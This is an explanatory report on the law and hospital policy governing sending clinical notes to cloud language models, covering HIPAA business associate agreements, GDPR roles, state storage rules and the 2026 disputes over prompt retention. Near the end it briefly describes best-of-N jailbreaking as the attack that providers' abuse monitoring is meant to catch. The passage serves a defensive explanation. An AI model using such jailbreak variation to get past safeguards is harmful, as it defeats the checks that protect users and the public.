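# Privacy constraints on sending clinical records to external cloud AI services: law, hospital policy and the effect on adoption

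## How a clinical note reaches a cloud model, and who has to agree

Hospitals record much of what they know about patients in prose, such as progress notes, referral letters, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarize and redraft this kind of text, and the strongest run on technology companies' servers. To use one of these, a hospital has to send identifiable health information to another organization's computers. Privacy law, contracts and the hospital's own policies set the terms for doing so.

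The appeal of these models is practical. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of 100 general medicine admissions, physicians revising summaries of hospital stays changed 31.5% of the text when a model had written it and 44.8% when another physician had. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina that answers questions about a single patient's chart. In a randomized trial, Scout cut the time clinicians needed for such tasks by 37.6%.

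Most of the legal terms come from US and EU law. In the United States, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 and the rules under it) covers protected health information (PHI), which is health information that someone could link to a person. An outside company generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement to handle PHI for a hospital. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. Under GDPR, the controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and the processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a hospital sends a note to a cloud model, the hospital is normally the controller and the cloud company is its processor.

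### One discharge summary, there and back

Staff at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital with about 1,300 beds, have published an unusually full account of how a clinical note reaches a cloud model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries by physicians with versions that a model wrote for the same patients. Blinded clinicians gave each set a median total of 14 points out of 15, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

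The American company Epic supplies the hospital's record system. An Epic tool collects basic demographic data, the main problem, the problem list, coded events and a set of clinical notes, each with its author, department and date, and puts them in chronological order. Laboratory values and imaging findings are included only where a clinician wrote them into a note. The tool adds Epic's instructions on style and content, whose exact wording Epic does not allow the hospital to publish. The resulting prompt is sent, encrypted, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on its cloud service, Azure. Epic chose the model, and the hospital's researchers could not replace it. The model's answer is in Dutch. In the version now in routine use, it appears in the record as a draft that the physician has to review and edit.

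Encryption protects a note only in transit. A model works on readable text, so the machine that runs it holds the decrypted note while it generates an answer. Mehri and colleagues write that the decrypted text stayed within the hospital's secure infrastructure and that neither Epic nor OpenAI received identifiable data. Since the model ran on Azure, the first statement seems to hold only if the hospital counts its contracted Azure service as part of its own infrastructure. That usage is legally defensible because a processor acts on the hospital's behalf, but the note was still sent to Microsoft's computers.

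Some hospitals send text to cloud models through a gateway they run themselves. Keio University's hospital in Tokyo, the setting of *EHR-MCP* (2025), copies its records every 24 hours into an internal data warehouse. A proxy inside the hospital sends text from the warehouse to Azure over a private encrypted connection, under a contract that bars training on it. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes a similar design for ChatEHR, the tool that answers questions about patient charts at Stanford's hospitals. Every request to any model goes through one gateway that Stanford hosts itself, which checks the user's authorization and logs the exchange. The gateway gives the hospital a single place to see what data leaves, but it also creates another copy of that data.

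### Why notes are harder to protect than tables

A hospital can remove patients' names from a table by deleting the name column, or it can send only the two or three columns it needs. A clinical note is free text, so identifying details can't be removed this way. Even without a name, a sentence saying that a woman lives above the bakery with her brother, the former mayor, identifies her to anyone in the town.

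Software that tries to find such details has to handle the way clinicians write. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, worked on dental notes full of tooth numbers, shorthand and the conventions of particular clinics. Methods built for general medical text do poorly on these notes. Language models can also infer a person's location, income or gender from text that looks innocuous, according to a review of 464 studies by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care*. De-identification, the removal or alteration of identifying details, therefore protects privacy only partly.

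One short question can send a large share of a patient's record to the model. At Duke, the median task used 0.63 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) among the heaviest fifth of users and 0.39 million among everyone else. Some of that is presumably the same passages sent more than once, because Scout searches a chart in several steps.

### Where copies remain

Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they do not store prompts or answers, and says it does not train on either without the customer's permission. Copies of prompts and answers do build up in the systems around the model.

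Duke keeps its own log of Scout use, sending every prompt and response to a searchable index reserved for PHI. This creates a second store of patient text outside the medical record, with its own set of readers.

How long the provider keeps clinical text depends largely on which features the hospital's programmers use. OpenAI keeps no conversation for most plain chat requests to its programming interface, keeps it for 30 days by default on a newer interface, and holds uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It may also hold encrypted intermediate data on the machine for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Separately, OpenAI monitors for harmful use, and its monitoring logs may contain prompts and answers and last up to 30 days by default. Only customers OpenAI has approved can have their text left out of these logs, for example under zero data retention (ZDR).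 Some features still store data under ZDR.

The provider's subcontractors may also handle the note. The list that OpenAI published in July 2026 includes several cloud hosts, a data warehouse in the United States that is not used under zero data retention (ZDR), and two content moderation firms with staff in the Philippines and elsewhere. The moderators see samples of text that OpenAI's systems have flagged, for the duration of the review. Those systems might flag a clinical note about an assault or an overdose.

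### Training, storage and access

Objections to cloud models often treat three separate worries as one. The first is that the provider will use patients' notes to train a model, which might later reproduce them for a stranger. The second is that a thief could steal a stored copy or a court could demand it. The third is that someone outside the hospital will read the notes.

A provider can restrict training, storage and human access separately. OpenAI has not trained on data from its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it stores prompts for monitoring. It also offers some approved customers an arrangement in which it keeps encrypted logs but bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Microsoft's automated review, by contrast, examines prompts without storing them. Groningen had human review by outside parties switched off.

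*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a survey at a German university hospital, argues that ChatGPT and many similar cloud services cannot meet a hospital's standards because they train on what users type. This is a fair reason to keep patient data out of consumer chatbots, but it does not apply to services whose terms exclude training. A hospital that still objects to those services needs an argument about storage or access.

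### Three ways to deploy

A hospital can buy directly from the model company. If it buys from OpenAI, OpenAI acts as the hospital's processor, a role set out in its *Data processing addendum* (2024). Under the current addendum, the customer authorizes the listed subcontractors in advance and may audit OpenAI no more than once a year. The hospital remains the controller, but its practical control consists of settings and contract clauses. One setting is location. OpenAI offers to store and process text in the United States or Europe, but for Britain and Japan it offers only storage in the country.

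The second way is to rent the same or a similar model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS). People describe this as running the model inside the hospital's own cloud account, but that is slightly inaccurate. On AWS, the hospital's account holds its settings and stored files, while the models run in separate accounts that AWS staff operate and the model companies cannot enter. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts with OpenAI, but its own employees may read prompts that its monitoring has flagged. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, a hospital can forbid all storage for most models, but for three recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, AWS keeps prompts for up to 30 days and may review them. The country where text is processed can also depend on the deployment option. On Azure, a "Global" deployment may process text anywhere Microsoft runs the model.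 Where the hospital uses the model through its record vendor, as in Groningen, the hospital may not be the one choosing among these options.

The third way is to run an open-weight model in-house. The developer of such a model releases the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it, but usually withholds the full details of how it was trained (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*). The same paper estimates that a workstation costing roughly $2,000 to $3,500 can run models of 14 to 33 billion parameters, and that larger models need servers. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports that University Hospital Bonn ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a single server with eight graphics processors. A hospital that runs its own model needs no outside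 data processor for the model itself and decides when the model changes, but it takes on the maintenance, backup capacity and incident response that a cloud company would otherwise sell it.

Local hosting does not automatically make data safe either. Nowak and colleagues stress that the hospital must itself protect chat histories, prompts and server logs, and that faulty configuration or compromised open-source components can still leak them.

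Published research provides little information about which way is common. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 464 studies that used real patient data, and 188 (40.5%) did not report where the model ran.

### Who signs off

Job titles vary between hospitals, but the questions are fairly constant. The privacy officer (in Europe, the data protection officer) asks which data go where and how long they stay there. In Bonn, that officer required a written assessment of the system's data flows and safeguards and a 30-day limit on storing chats, even though the model ran on site.

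The security officer asks how the system could fail or leak. Bonn's security officer wanted a live audit and a separate document on architecture and access controls. Duke's security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026, and its testers tried and failed to pull one patient's data into another's session. But they found that an early version relied on the record system to decide who could see which patient, and that the audit logs needed independent verification. Duke fixed both problems before the wider rollout.

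The legal and procurement offices handle the contract. Lawyers check its terms on subcontractors, audit rights, where data is processed and who is responsible for a breach. In Japan, according to the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, government guidelines require hospitals and vendors to document how they divide responsibility, including across chains of cloud suppliers. Procurement asks about price and reliability, and should also ask how long the vendor will keep a model version available. Nahm and colleagues warn that vendors often retire versions within months, after which a hospital has to validate its tools again.

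Clinical governance covers whether the output is right and who checks it. Testers at Duke caught the model adding up medication doses wrongly in draft discharge summaries, an error that only readers familiar with clinical notes could spot. These checks have nothing to do with privacy but are part of the same approval process, so the time a hospital takes to clear a tool is a poor measure of the burden of privacy rules. Duke's security office approved Scout on April 3, 2026, and the compliance office and the clinical algorithm committee had also approved it by April 27. System-wide access began on July 9, and clinicians kept joining under a research protocol in the meantime.

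Bonn also needed the agreement of its works council, which represents employees, and its compliance department. The works council insisted that use stay voluntary and that nobody monitor staff through usage statistics. The compliance department, applying the EU's AI Act, required a training course before anyone could log in. The board of directors funded the project and gave it its formal basis.

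### Ban, condition and caution

When a hospital says it cannot send notes to a cloud model, it may mean any of three things. A legal ban forbids the transfer outright. A legal condition permits it once the hospital has met a requirement, such as signing a contract or completing a risk assessment. Institutional caution is the hospital's own decision to be stricter than the law requires. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether removing the obstacle would take new legislation, more paperwork, or a change of mind by the hospital's leadership.

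Research papers often blur the difference between a ban on cloud processing and conditions on it. Chuang and colleagues write in their abstract that extraction from clinical notes "must run locally", but later write that cloud processing depends on institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* states that privacy laws often require data to stay in "secure environments" and treats this as a difficulty for models available only in the cloud, without considering whether a contracted cloud service could qualify. Nahm and colleagues, who favor local models, state the US position more exactly. They write that cloud use can comply with HIPAA through a business associate agreement, and they object to the dependence on vendors that comes with it.

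A single hospital policy can combine legal requirements with the hospital's own choices. When Stanford Medicine launched an internal chatbot, it told staff that this was the only LLM cleared for sensitive data and that public versions such as ChatGPT were not approved. Excluding public chatbots reflects the law, since they come without the contract HIPAA requires, but restricting staff to a single tool was Stanford's own choice.

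Nowak and colleagues write that hospitals in many countries do not permit external LLM services for clinical data, and they list both HIPAA and the GDPR among the concerns. Yet Groningen, which is under the same GDPR as Bonn, sends its notes to Azure and involved its privacy officers throughout. One hospital's practice does not settle what the law allows, but it suggests that the GDPR alone does not ban sending notes to an external service. The difference between the two hospitals must then come from national or state law, a condition that one of them found too burdensome to meet, or caution.

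## United States: the federal privacy law and the contract it requires

HIPAA lets a hospital send identifiable notes to an outside model without asking the patient if the hospital has a permitted purpose, a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company that receives the notes, and a security assessment that covers the arrangement. The rules are in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 160 (eCFR, *General Administrative Requirements*) covers definitions, penalties and conflicts with state law. Part 164 (eCFR, *Security and Privacy*) contains the Privacy Rule on who may use protected health information (PHI) and why, the Security Rule on protecting electronic PHI, and the Breach Notification Rule.

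Part 164 contains nothing specific to language models. The closest official guidance is a set of eleven questions and answers on cloud computing from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA through its Office for Civil Rights. In the first answer, HHS says that a hospital may store or process PHI in a cloud service as long as it has a BAA with the provider and otherwise follows the rules.

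### The purpose has to be the hospital's own

A hospital may use and disclose PHI for its own treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality review, staff training and business management. It may ask for the patient's consent but does not have to. Treatment includes coordinating care between providers, so drafting a discharge summary counts as treatment because the summary tells the next doctor what happened in hospital.

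Psychotherapy notes are the main exception. These are a therapist's notes on what a patient said in counseling, kept apart from the rest of the record. Nearly every use beyond the therapist's own treatment of the patient needs written authorization. Software that gathers notes automatically therefore has to leave them out, but it can include ordinary psychiatric progress notes from the main chart.

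Using the same notes to improve the vendor's own product is a different purpose. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which advises health systems and AI vendors, argues in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that training a model on PHI requires either a strong case that the training counts as the hospital's own operations or each patient's authorization.

### Who is a business associate

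A business associate is a person or company outside the hospital's workforce that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on the hospital's behalf. HHS applies the definition to cloud providers even when they hold only encrypted data and do not have the decryption key.

The BAA requirement has an exception for "conduits" such as the postal service. HHS limits it to services that only transmit information, with no storage beyond what transmission requires. A model provider processes the note to generate new text, so it seems unlikely to qualify. Zero data retention (ZDR) lowers the risk to patients, but the hospital still needs a BAA because the provider receives the note.

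The same status passes down the chain of suppliers. If an American hospital used the arrangement in Groningen, where a tool from the record vendor Epic calls a model on Microsoft's cloud, it would need a BAA with Epic, and Epic would need one with Microsoft. The hospital itself would not need one with Microsoft. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, advises hospitals in *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) to check that their BAAs explicitly allow access by every company in the chain, including subcontractors and hosts.

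### What the contract must contain

HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten required terms. The contract must state what the vendor may do with PHI and forbid anything else, apart from what the law requires. The vendor must follow the Security Rule, report any use outside the contract, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records or to learn who has received them, and it must follow the Privacy Rule when it carries out the hospital's duties under that rule. HHS may inspect the vendor's books and practices. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. The hospital may end the contract early over a serious violation.

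HIPAA does not require a vendor to delete prompts immediately or keep them in the United States. HHS states that the rules also give customers no right to audit a vendor's security, though they can negotiate for one.

Other clauses are optional and favor the vendor. A BAA may let the vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". That phrase could plausibly cover monitoring for misuse, but a hospital is better off if the contract says so. A BAA may also let the vendor de-identify the notes. Once the notes meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what the vendor does with them, which a hospital could miss if it reads only the clause on training with PHI.

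### How much to send

Under the minimum-necessary standard, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what is needed for the purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, which is why one doctor can send another a whole chart. A cloud company is not a health care provider, so the wording of the exemption does not seem to cover a prompt sent to a model, even if the prompt is for treatment.

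This matters most for tools that search a whole record. At Duke, the median task for such a tool used hundreds of thousands of tokens. A hospital can defend that volume if the question needs the full chart, as a search for an old drug reaction might. It would be harder to defend for a summary of a three-day stay. The standard requires reasonable efforts, so someone at the hospital has to judge how much to send and preferably record the reasons.

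### The risk analysis

The Security Rule requires a hospital to make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to all the electronic PHI it holds. The hospital must reduce those risks to a reasonable level, taking into account its size, its technical capabilities, the cost of each measure and the likely harm. It must repeat the evaluation when its systems change and keep the paperwork for six years.

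Some of the specific measures are "required" and others are "addressable". A hospital can decline an addressable measure if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent one where that is reasonable. Encryption is addressable, but in practice a hospital would struggle to justify sending notes to a cloud model over an unencrypted connection.

For a language model, most of the analysis consists of tracing where the text goes. Morgan Lewis recommends mapping where patient information enters the system, where it is stored, even briefly, who can access it and what appears in the output, and updating the map whenever the software changes. HHS allows storage on foreign servers under a BAA but expects the hospital to weigh the added risk of hacking and the difficulty of enforcing privacy protections abroad.

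### Breaches and penalties

HIPAA treats any disclosure that its privacy rules do not permit as a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, it has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether the recipient viewed it, and how far the hospital has limited the damage.

If the presumption stands, the hospital must tell each affected patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify HHS, at the same time as the patients if the breach affects 500 or more people and in an annual report if it affects fewer. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also notify prominent local media.

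A business associate has its own 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach. In most cases the hospital's 60 days start only when it learns of the breach, so a patient could lawfully hear about a leak at a model company 120 days after the company found it. If the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor finds out. HHS suggests that the parties may want to set a shorter deadline in the BAA. This is among the more useful terms to negotiate for a hospital with any bargaining power.

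Properly encrypted data is exempt from breach notification as long as the key stays safe. The exemption covers a stolen encrypted disk, but it would not cover readable prompts in a provider's monitoring log.

Both hospitals and their business associates can be fined, and the amount depends on how much the violator was at fault. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) raised the amounts effective January 28, 2026, and a summary by the consultancy Mercer, *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), gives the new figures. The new amounts probably still apply, judging by Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

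| Degree of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap for one provision, 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | $100,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $250,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

The caps in the last column, shown before inflation, come from a lenient policy that HHS announced in 2019. The regulation sets the same cap, $2,190,294, for every level of fault, and Mercer complains that the yearly updates still do not reconcile the two. Under the 2019 policy, a hospital that had reasonable cause for sending thousands of notes without a BAA would pay at most about $100,000 a year for violating the BAA requirement, though HHS could add penalties for other violations, such as a missing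 risk analysis. These sums are small for a large hospital group, whose lawyers probably worry more about lawsuits, the cost of notifying patients and bad publicity.

### Worked example: a discharge summary through OpenAI's interface

Suppose a hospital wants its own software to send clinical notes to OpenAI's API and get back a draft discharge summary. The purpose is treatment, so patients do not have to authorize the disclosure. OpenAI will receive PHI on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital needs a BAA, which OpenAI calls its Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum.

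Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) posted on January 8, a hospital needs more than a signed contract. Its account must also have either ZDR or "modified abuse monitoring", a setting that keeps customers' text out of the misuse logs but still lets other features store data. OpenAI set this condition itself, and it is stricter than anything in HIPAA.

Next, the programmers have to choose an endpoint, one of the addresses through which software reaches OpenAI's functions. OpenAI lists 21 as eligible for PHI, including those for plain chat requests, the newer "responses" interface, file uploads, batch jobs, speech transcription and fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on the customer's examples. OpenAI permits these uses "even if data is retained", so an eligible endpoint may still store data. For a single summary, a plain chat request with the notes in the prompt leaves less data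 stored than the responses interface or a file upload.

Fine-tuning is on the list, so OpenAI will accept PHI for it, but the hospital must still determine whether its purpose permits the training. Morgan Lewis advises hospitals to avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model stays in a closed environment built by or for them.

The software should then select the notes from the current admission, add earlier records only where the summary depends on them, and leave out psychotherapy notes. It should run on a hospital account with the right settings, and staff should not be able to switch to another account.

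Logging is mainly the hospital's responsibility. The Security Rule requires it to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic PHI. Under ZDR the provider keeps no copy of the exchange, so if a clinician later finds another patient's diagnosis in a draft, the hospital's log may be the only record of what was sent and when. That log also contains PHI and needs the same protection as the chart. A clinician should check each draft before it enters the record because, as Foley & Lardner point out, putting one patient's information into another's chart could itself be a breach.

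The hospital could also rent a model through Microsoft, where the contract works differently. In *BAA for Azure Foundry models*, Tran (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how a health technology company could get a BAA within a week, having found no public instructions. Microsoft's moderators answered that there was nothing to sign because the BAA is part of the standard data protection terms and applies automatically to customers on the main business agreements. By default, Microsoft keeps data for 30 days, and only "managed" customers can apply to opt out.

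So Microsoft's BAA can cover a service that stores text for 30 days, while OpenAI requires a change to its monitoring first. Both arrangements can satisfy HIPAA, which does not set a maximum retention period. Anthropic's 30-day rule for some of its models, which became a dispute in 2026, raises the same question. A hospital should still check the contract itself, because the forum moderators gave a single answer for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a forum reply is weak evidence that one BAA covers every company whose model Microsoft offers.

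The exchange also suggests one reason hospitals may be slow to adopt these services. Tran's company lacked clear information about a contract that, by Microsoft's account, it probably already had. One forum post is weak evidence of how common this obstacle is, but a change in the law would not remove it.

### Why a personal account fails, and the Oregon case

If a doctor pastes the same notes into a personal ChatGPT account, the summary may be just as good, but the hospital has no BAA for that account. HHS states that using a cloud service for PHI without a BAA violates the rules. This is true even if no one is harmed. Turning off training in the account's settings does not remove the need for a BAA. Deleting the patient's name is not enough either, because a note can still identify the patient without it.

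A patient could in principle authorize the upload, but Morgan Lewis warns that this carries legal, operational and reputational risks. Few hospitals would want to collect authorization forms at discharge.

The provider may also have duties. Under the cloud guidance, a company that meets the definition of a business associate must follow HIPAA even if it never signed a BAA. A company that did not know it held PHI has a defense if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. It is less clear whether a consumer chatbot's provider acts "on behalf of" a hospital when a single doctor uses the chatbot without permission.

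In July 2016, HHS reached a settlement with Oregon Health and Science University, which had stored the electronic PHI of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA. Trainee doctors had kept patient lists in Google's online spreadsheets so that they could share them, much as a trainee today might use a chatbot. According to Caspio's *How to Choose HIPAA-Compliant Cloud Services for Healthcare*, a software vendor's guide, the settlement was $2.7 million. It also covered other failures, including unencrypted laptops, so the amount does not show what the penalty would be for a missing BAA alone.

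HHS does not appear to have announced a comparable settlement over a language model. This is weak evidence that hospitals are complying, because investigations take years and HHS can act only on what it learns about. Since late 2024 it has run an enforcement campaign on missing or inadequate risk analyses, which could uncover AI projects that hospitals left out of theirs.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they may be able to sue under state law. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, over an AI scribe, a tool that records consultations and drafts the notes. The claims are based on California's recording and medical confidentiality laws, so a valid BAA would not by itself defeat them.

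### Stricter state rules and addiction records

HIPAA overrides state laws that conflict with it but leaves stricter state privacy rules in force. Two large states have used this exception to restrict where records are kept.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, has required hospitals since January 1, 2026 to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, including copies held by a cloud company. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. A 2023 amendment to Florida's law on electronic health records requires providers that use certified record systems to keep any patient information stored off site or in the cloud within the continental United States, its territories or Canada.

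The Florida and Texas laws both concern storage, and a model may process a prompt without storing it, so it is unclear whether a few seconds of processing on a foreign server would break either law. A 30-day monitoring log kept abroad is a clearer problem, at least in Florida, where the law covers "all patient information" stored off site. In Texas, the answer would depend on whether a log of prompts is an electronic health record. Neither law makes clear whether a reviewer in another country may read a flagged prompt on a server in Virginia. A cautious hospital would choose processing within the United States and avoid deployment options that may send text anywhere in the world.

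A separate set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from federally assisted addiction-treatment programs. A general hospital may have such a program in only one unit. Part 2 generally requires the patient's written consent even for disclosures that HIPAA would allow without it, such as those for treatment. It also bars using the records against the patient in legal proceedings without consent or a court order.

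HHS brought Part 2 closer to HIPAA in a 2024 rule, with compliance due by February 16, 2026. A patient can now give one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A program may also share records without the patient's consent with a company that provides services to it, under a written agreement, and the 2024 rule added business associates to that category. A program can therefore use a cloud model with these records, but the contract has to cover Part 2 as well as HIPAA. In practice, the records can be hard to identify. Once a counselor's note has been copied into a general progress note, the software that assembles a prompt may have no label showing that Part 2 applies.

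### The proposed Security Rule

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory, with limited exceptions. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through it. Each business associate would have to verify in writing every year that it had the required technical safeguards, and to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating its emergency plan.

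The revision was not in force as of July 9, 2026, when the eCFR text of Part 164 still classed some measures, including encryption, as addressable. Hospitals that cite the proposal as a reason to wait are not yet bound by it, although a hospital negotiating a multi-year contract has some reason to plan for it.

For cloud models, the proposal would mostly require paperwork that careful hospitals already produce, such as the data map. The annual verification would be new and would address a gap in the BAA.

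### Does a BAA protect patients enough?

The vendor's compliance is difficult to check. A hospital accepts the vendor's written assurance and has no general duty to test it. Under the Privacy Rule, the hospital is at fault for a vendor's violations if it knew of a pattern of them and did not take reasonable steps to stop it, but a hospital that never checks is unlikely to know. The patient is not a party to the contract and may never learn the vendor's name.

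Defenders of the BAA can answer that other safeguards support it. The vendor is directly liable to HHS, the same duties bind its subcontractors, and HHS can demand its records. Large cloud companies also have more security staff than most hospitals. These points are strongest for standard services from large providers. By contrast, Foley & Lardner describe AI scribe vendors that offered contracts with no compliant BAA, with disclaimers that removed nearly all their liability, or with permission to train on PHI in ways that HIPAA does not allow.

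In early 2026, after HHS had asked for comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) urged the department to put patient protections ahead of faster adoption. EPIC is a privacy advocacy group in Washington and has no connection with the record vendor Epic. It accepts that HIPAA already governs hospitals and business associates that use AI on PHI, but it objects that giving a developer patient data to train or tune a model increases the number of people who could expose it, and that de-identification is weaker than the law assumes.

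EPIC points to a Google project that nearly published chest X-rays in which patients' jewelry was visible, and to a lawsuit over University of Chicago records that still contained treatment dates and doctors' notes. It asks for separate, explicit consent before anyone trains a model on a patient's de-identified data. It also asks for rules limiting the PHI in any health AI system to the minimum necessary, a re-examination of de-identification methods, and stronger security.

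Both of EPIC's examples involve data that a hospital or developer shared for research or model building. They are good evidence against relaxing the rules on reuse, and they are relevant to the optional BAA clause that lets a vendor de-identify notes and keep the de-identified data. They are much weaker evidence about a hospital that sends a note to a contracted model, receives a draft and allows no training. EPIC's consent proposal would barely affect that hospital, but its call for data minimization would affect it more, because a summary tool that sends the whole chart would need a better justification than many hospitals now have to write down.

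EPIC also overstates how strict the current law is. It writes that hospitals using AI may use PHI only when "strictly necessary", whereas the rule requires reasonable efforts to limit it. A hospital lawyer who followed EPIC's reading could reject a tool that HIPAA allows.

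## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for thirty days

HIPAA sets no limit on how long a vendor may keep a hospital's prompts, so the retention period depends on the vendor's terms. Many companies in regulated industries had come to expect zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. OpenAI responded in August with a design meant to preserve it, and Anthropic announced a similar design on September 1.

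### What ZDR removes and what it leaves

Providers check prompts and answers with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of harmful use such as hacking or weapons work. By default, they also store the text so that they can run further checks and staff can read what a classifier has flagged. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data*, the company deletes text sent through its programming interface within 30 days unless it needs to keep it longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. OpenAI has the same 30-day default.

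ZDR removes the stored text, but the classifiers still run. Anthropic keeps their results even for ZDR customers, and it may still store text to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews it. This could affect a hospital that sends clinical photographs of children, but not one that sends only notes.

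OpenAI and Anthropic both grant zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers they approve. OpenAI also makes its ZDR customers responsible for their own users' conduct. The drawback of ZDR for providers is that their classifiers check each request in isolation, and the providers don't keep the text afterward.

### Anthropic's rule of June 9

Anthropic records that on March 29, 2026, its staff sent leadership an internal report on data retention. The new retention rule took effect on June 9 and applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable is available to any customer and has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Mythos is available only to approved partners.

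Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to designate a model as "covered" when its abilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and would make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic or its cloud partner then keeps all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, whether the customer buys from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Older Claude models kept their zero-data-retention (ZDR) option. Anthropic designated versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models on August 31 and November 9.

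The safety argument is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires storing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The company argues that espionage and data extortion campaigns also show up only when classifiers can compare many requests.

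Anthropic also blocked its staff from reading the stored text by default. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic wrote that the retention rule would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A company looking for an excuse to collect data would be unlikely to write this, but the statement is not evidence that the rule works.

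### What the rule meant for a hospital

A BAA and ZDR are different things, and a hospital can have either one without the other. Anthropic's rule affected only ZDR.

In Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, the company sets out which combinations allow access to the new models. The main ones for a hospital are these:

| Account with Anthropic | Does Anthropic store prompts? | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it use Fable 5? |
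|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready programming interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary programming interface with ZDR | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary programming interface without ZDR | Yes | No | Yes |

The BAA covers the first three rows, so a hospital can lawfully send PHI through any of them. A hospital that already had a HIPAA-ready account with standard retention could use Fable 5 without changing anything. A hospital that had chosen ZDR, perhaps because its privacy office thought it safer, got an error when its software called the new model.

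The last row shows the dangerous case. A hospital with ZDR could open a separate workspace, turn on retention there and reach Fable 5 within minutes, but its BAA would not cover that workspace. A programmer who sent real patient notes through it would violate HIPAA, and the software might not block the request. Anthropic warns customers not to send PHI this way.

The compliant route for such a hospital was to ask Anthropic for a HIPAA-ready account. Anthropic does not allow HIPAA readiness and ZDR on the same account for its programming interface, so a hospital that wanted both would need two accounts and have to control which software used each one. HIPAA-ready accounts also lack some features, such as batch jobs and file uploads.

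Anthropic's statements appear to conflict on whether its BAA covers hospitals that rent Claude through another company's cloud. On the page with the table, Anthropic writes that the BAA does not apply to services bought through a third-party cloud provider. On its general page about BAAs, it lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalog of models, among the covered services. Both statements may be true of different purchasing arrangements, but a hospital would want written confirmation of which contract covers it before sending a clinical note.

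None of this was a legal ban, but a hospital whose own policy required zero data retention (ZDR) had to change the policy, do without the newest models or wait.

### The case against stored copies

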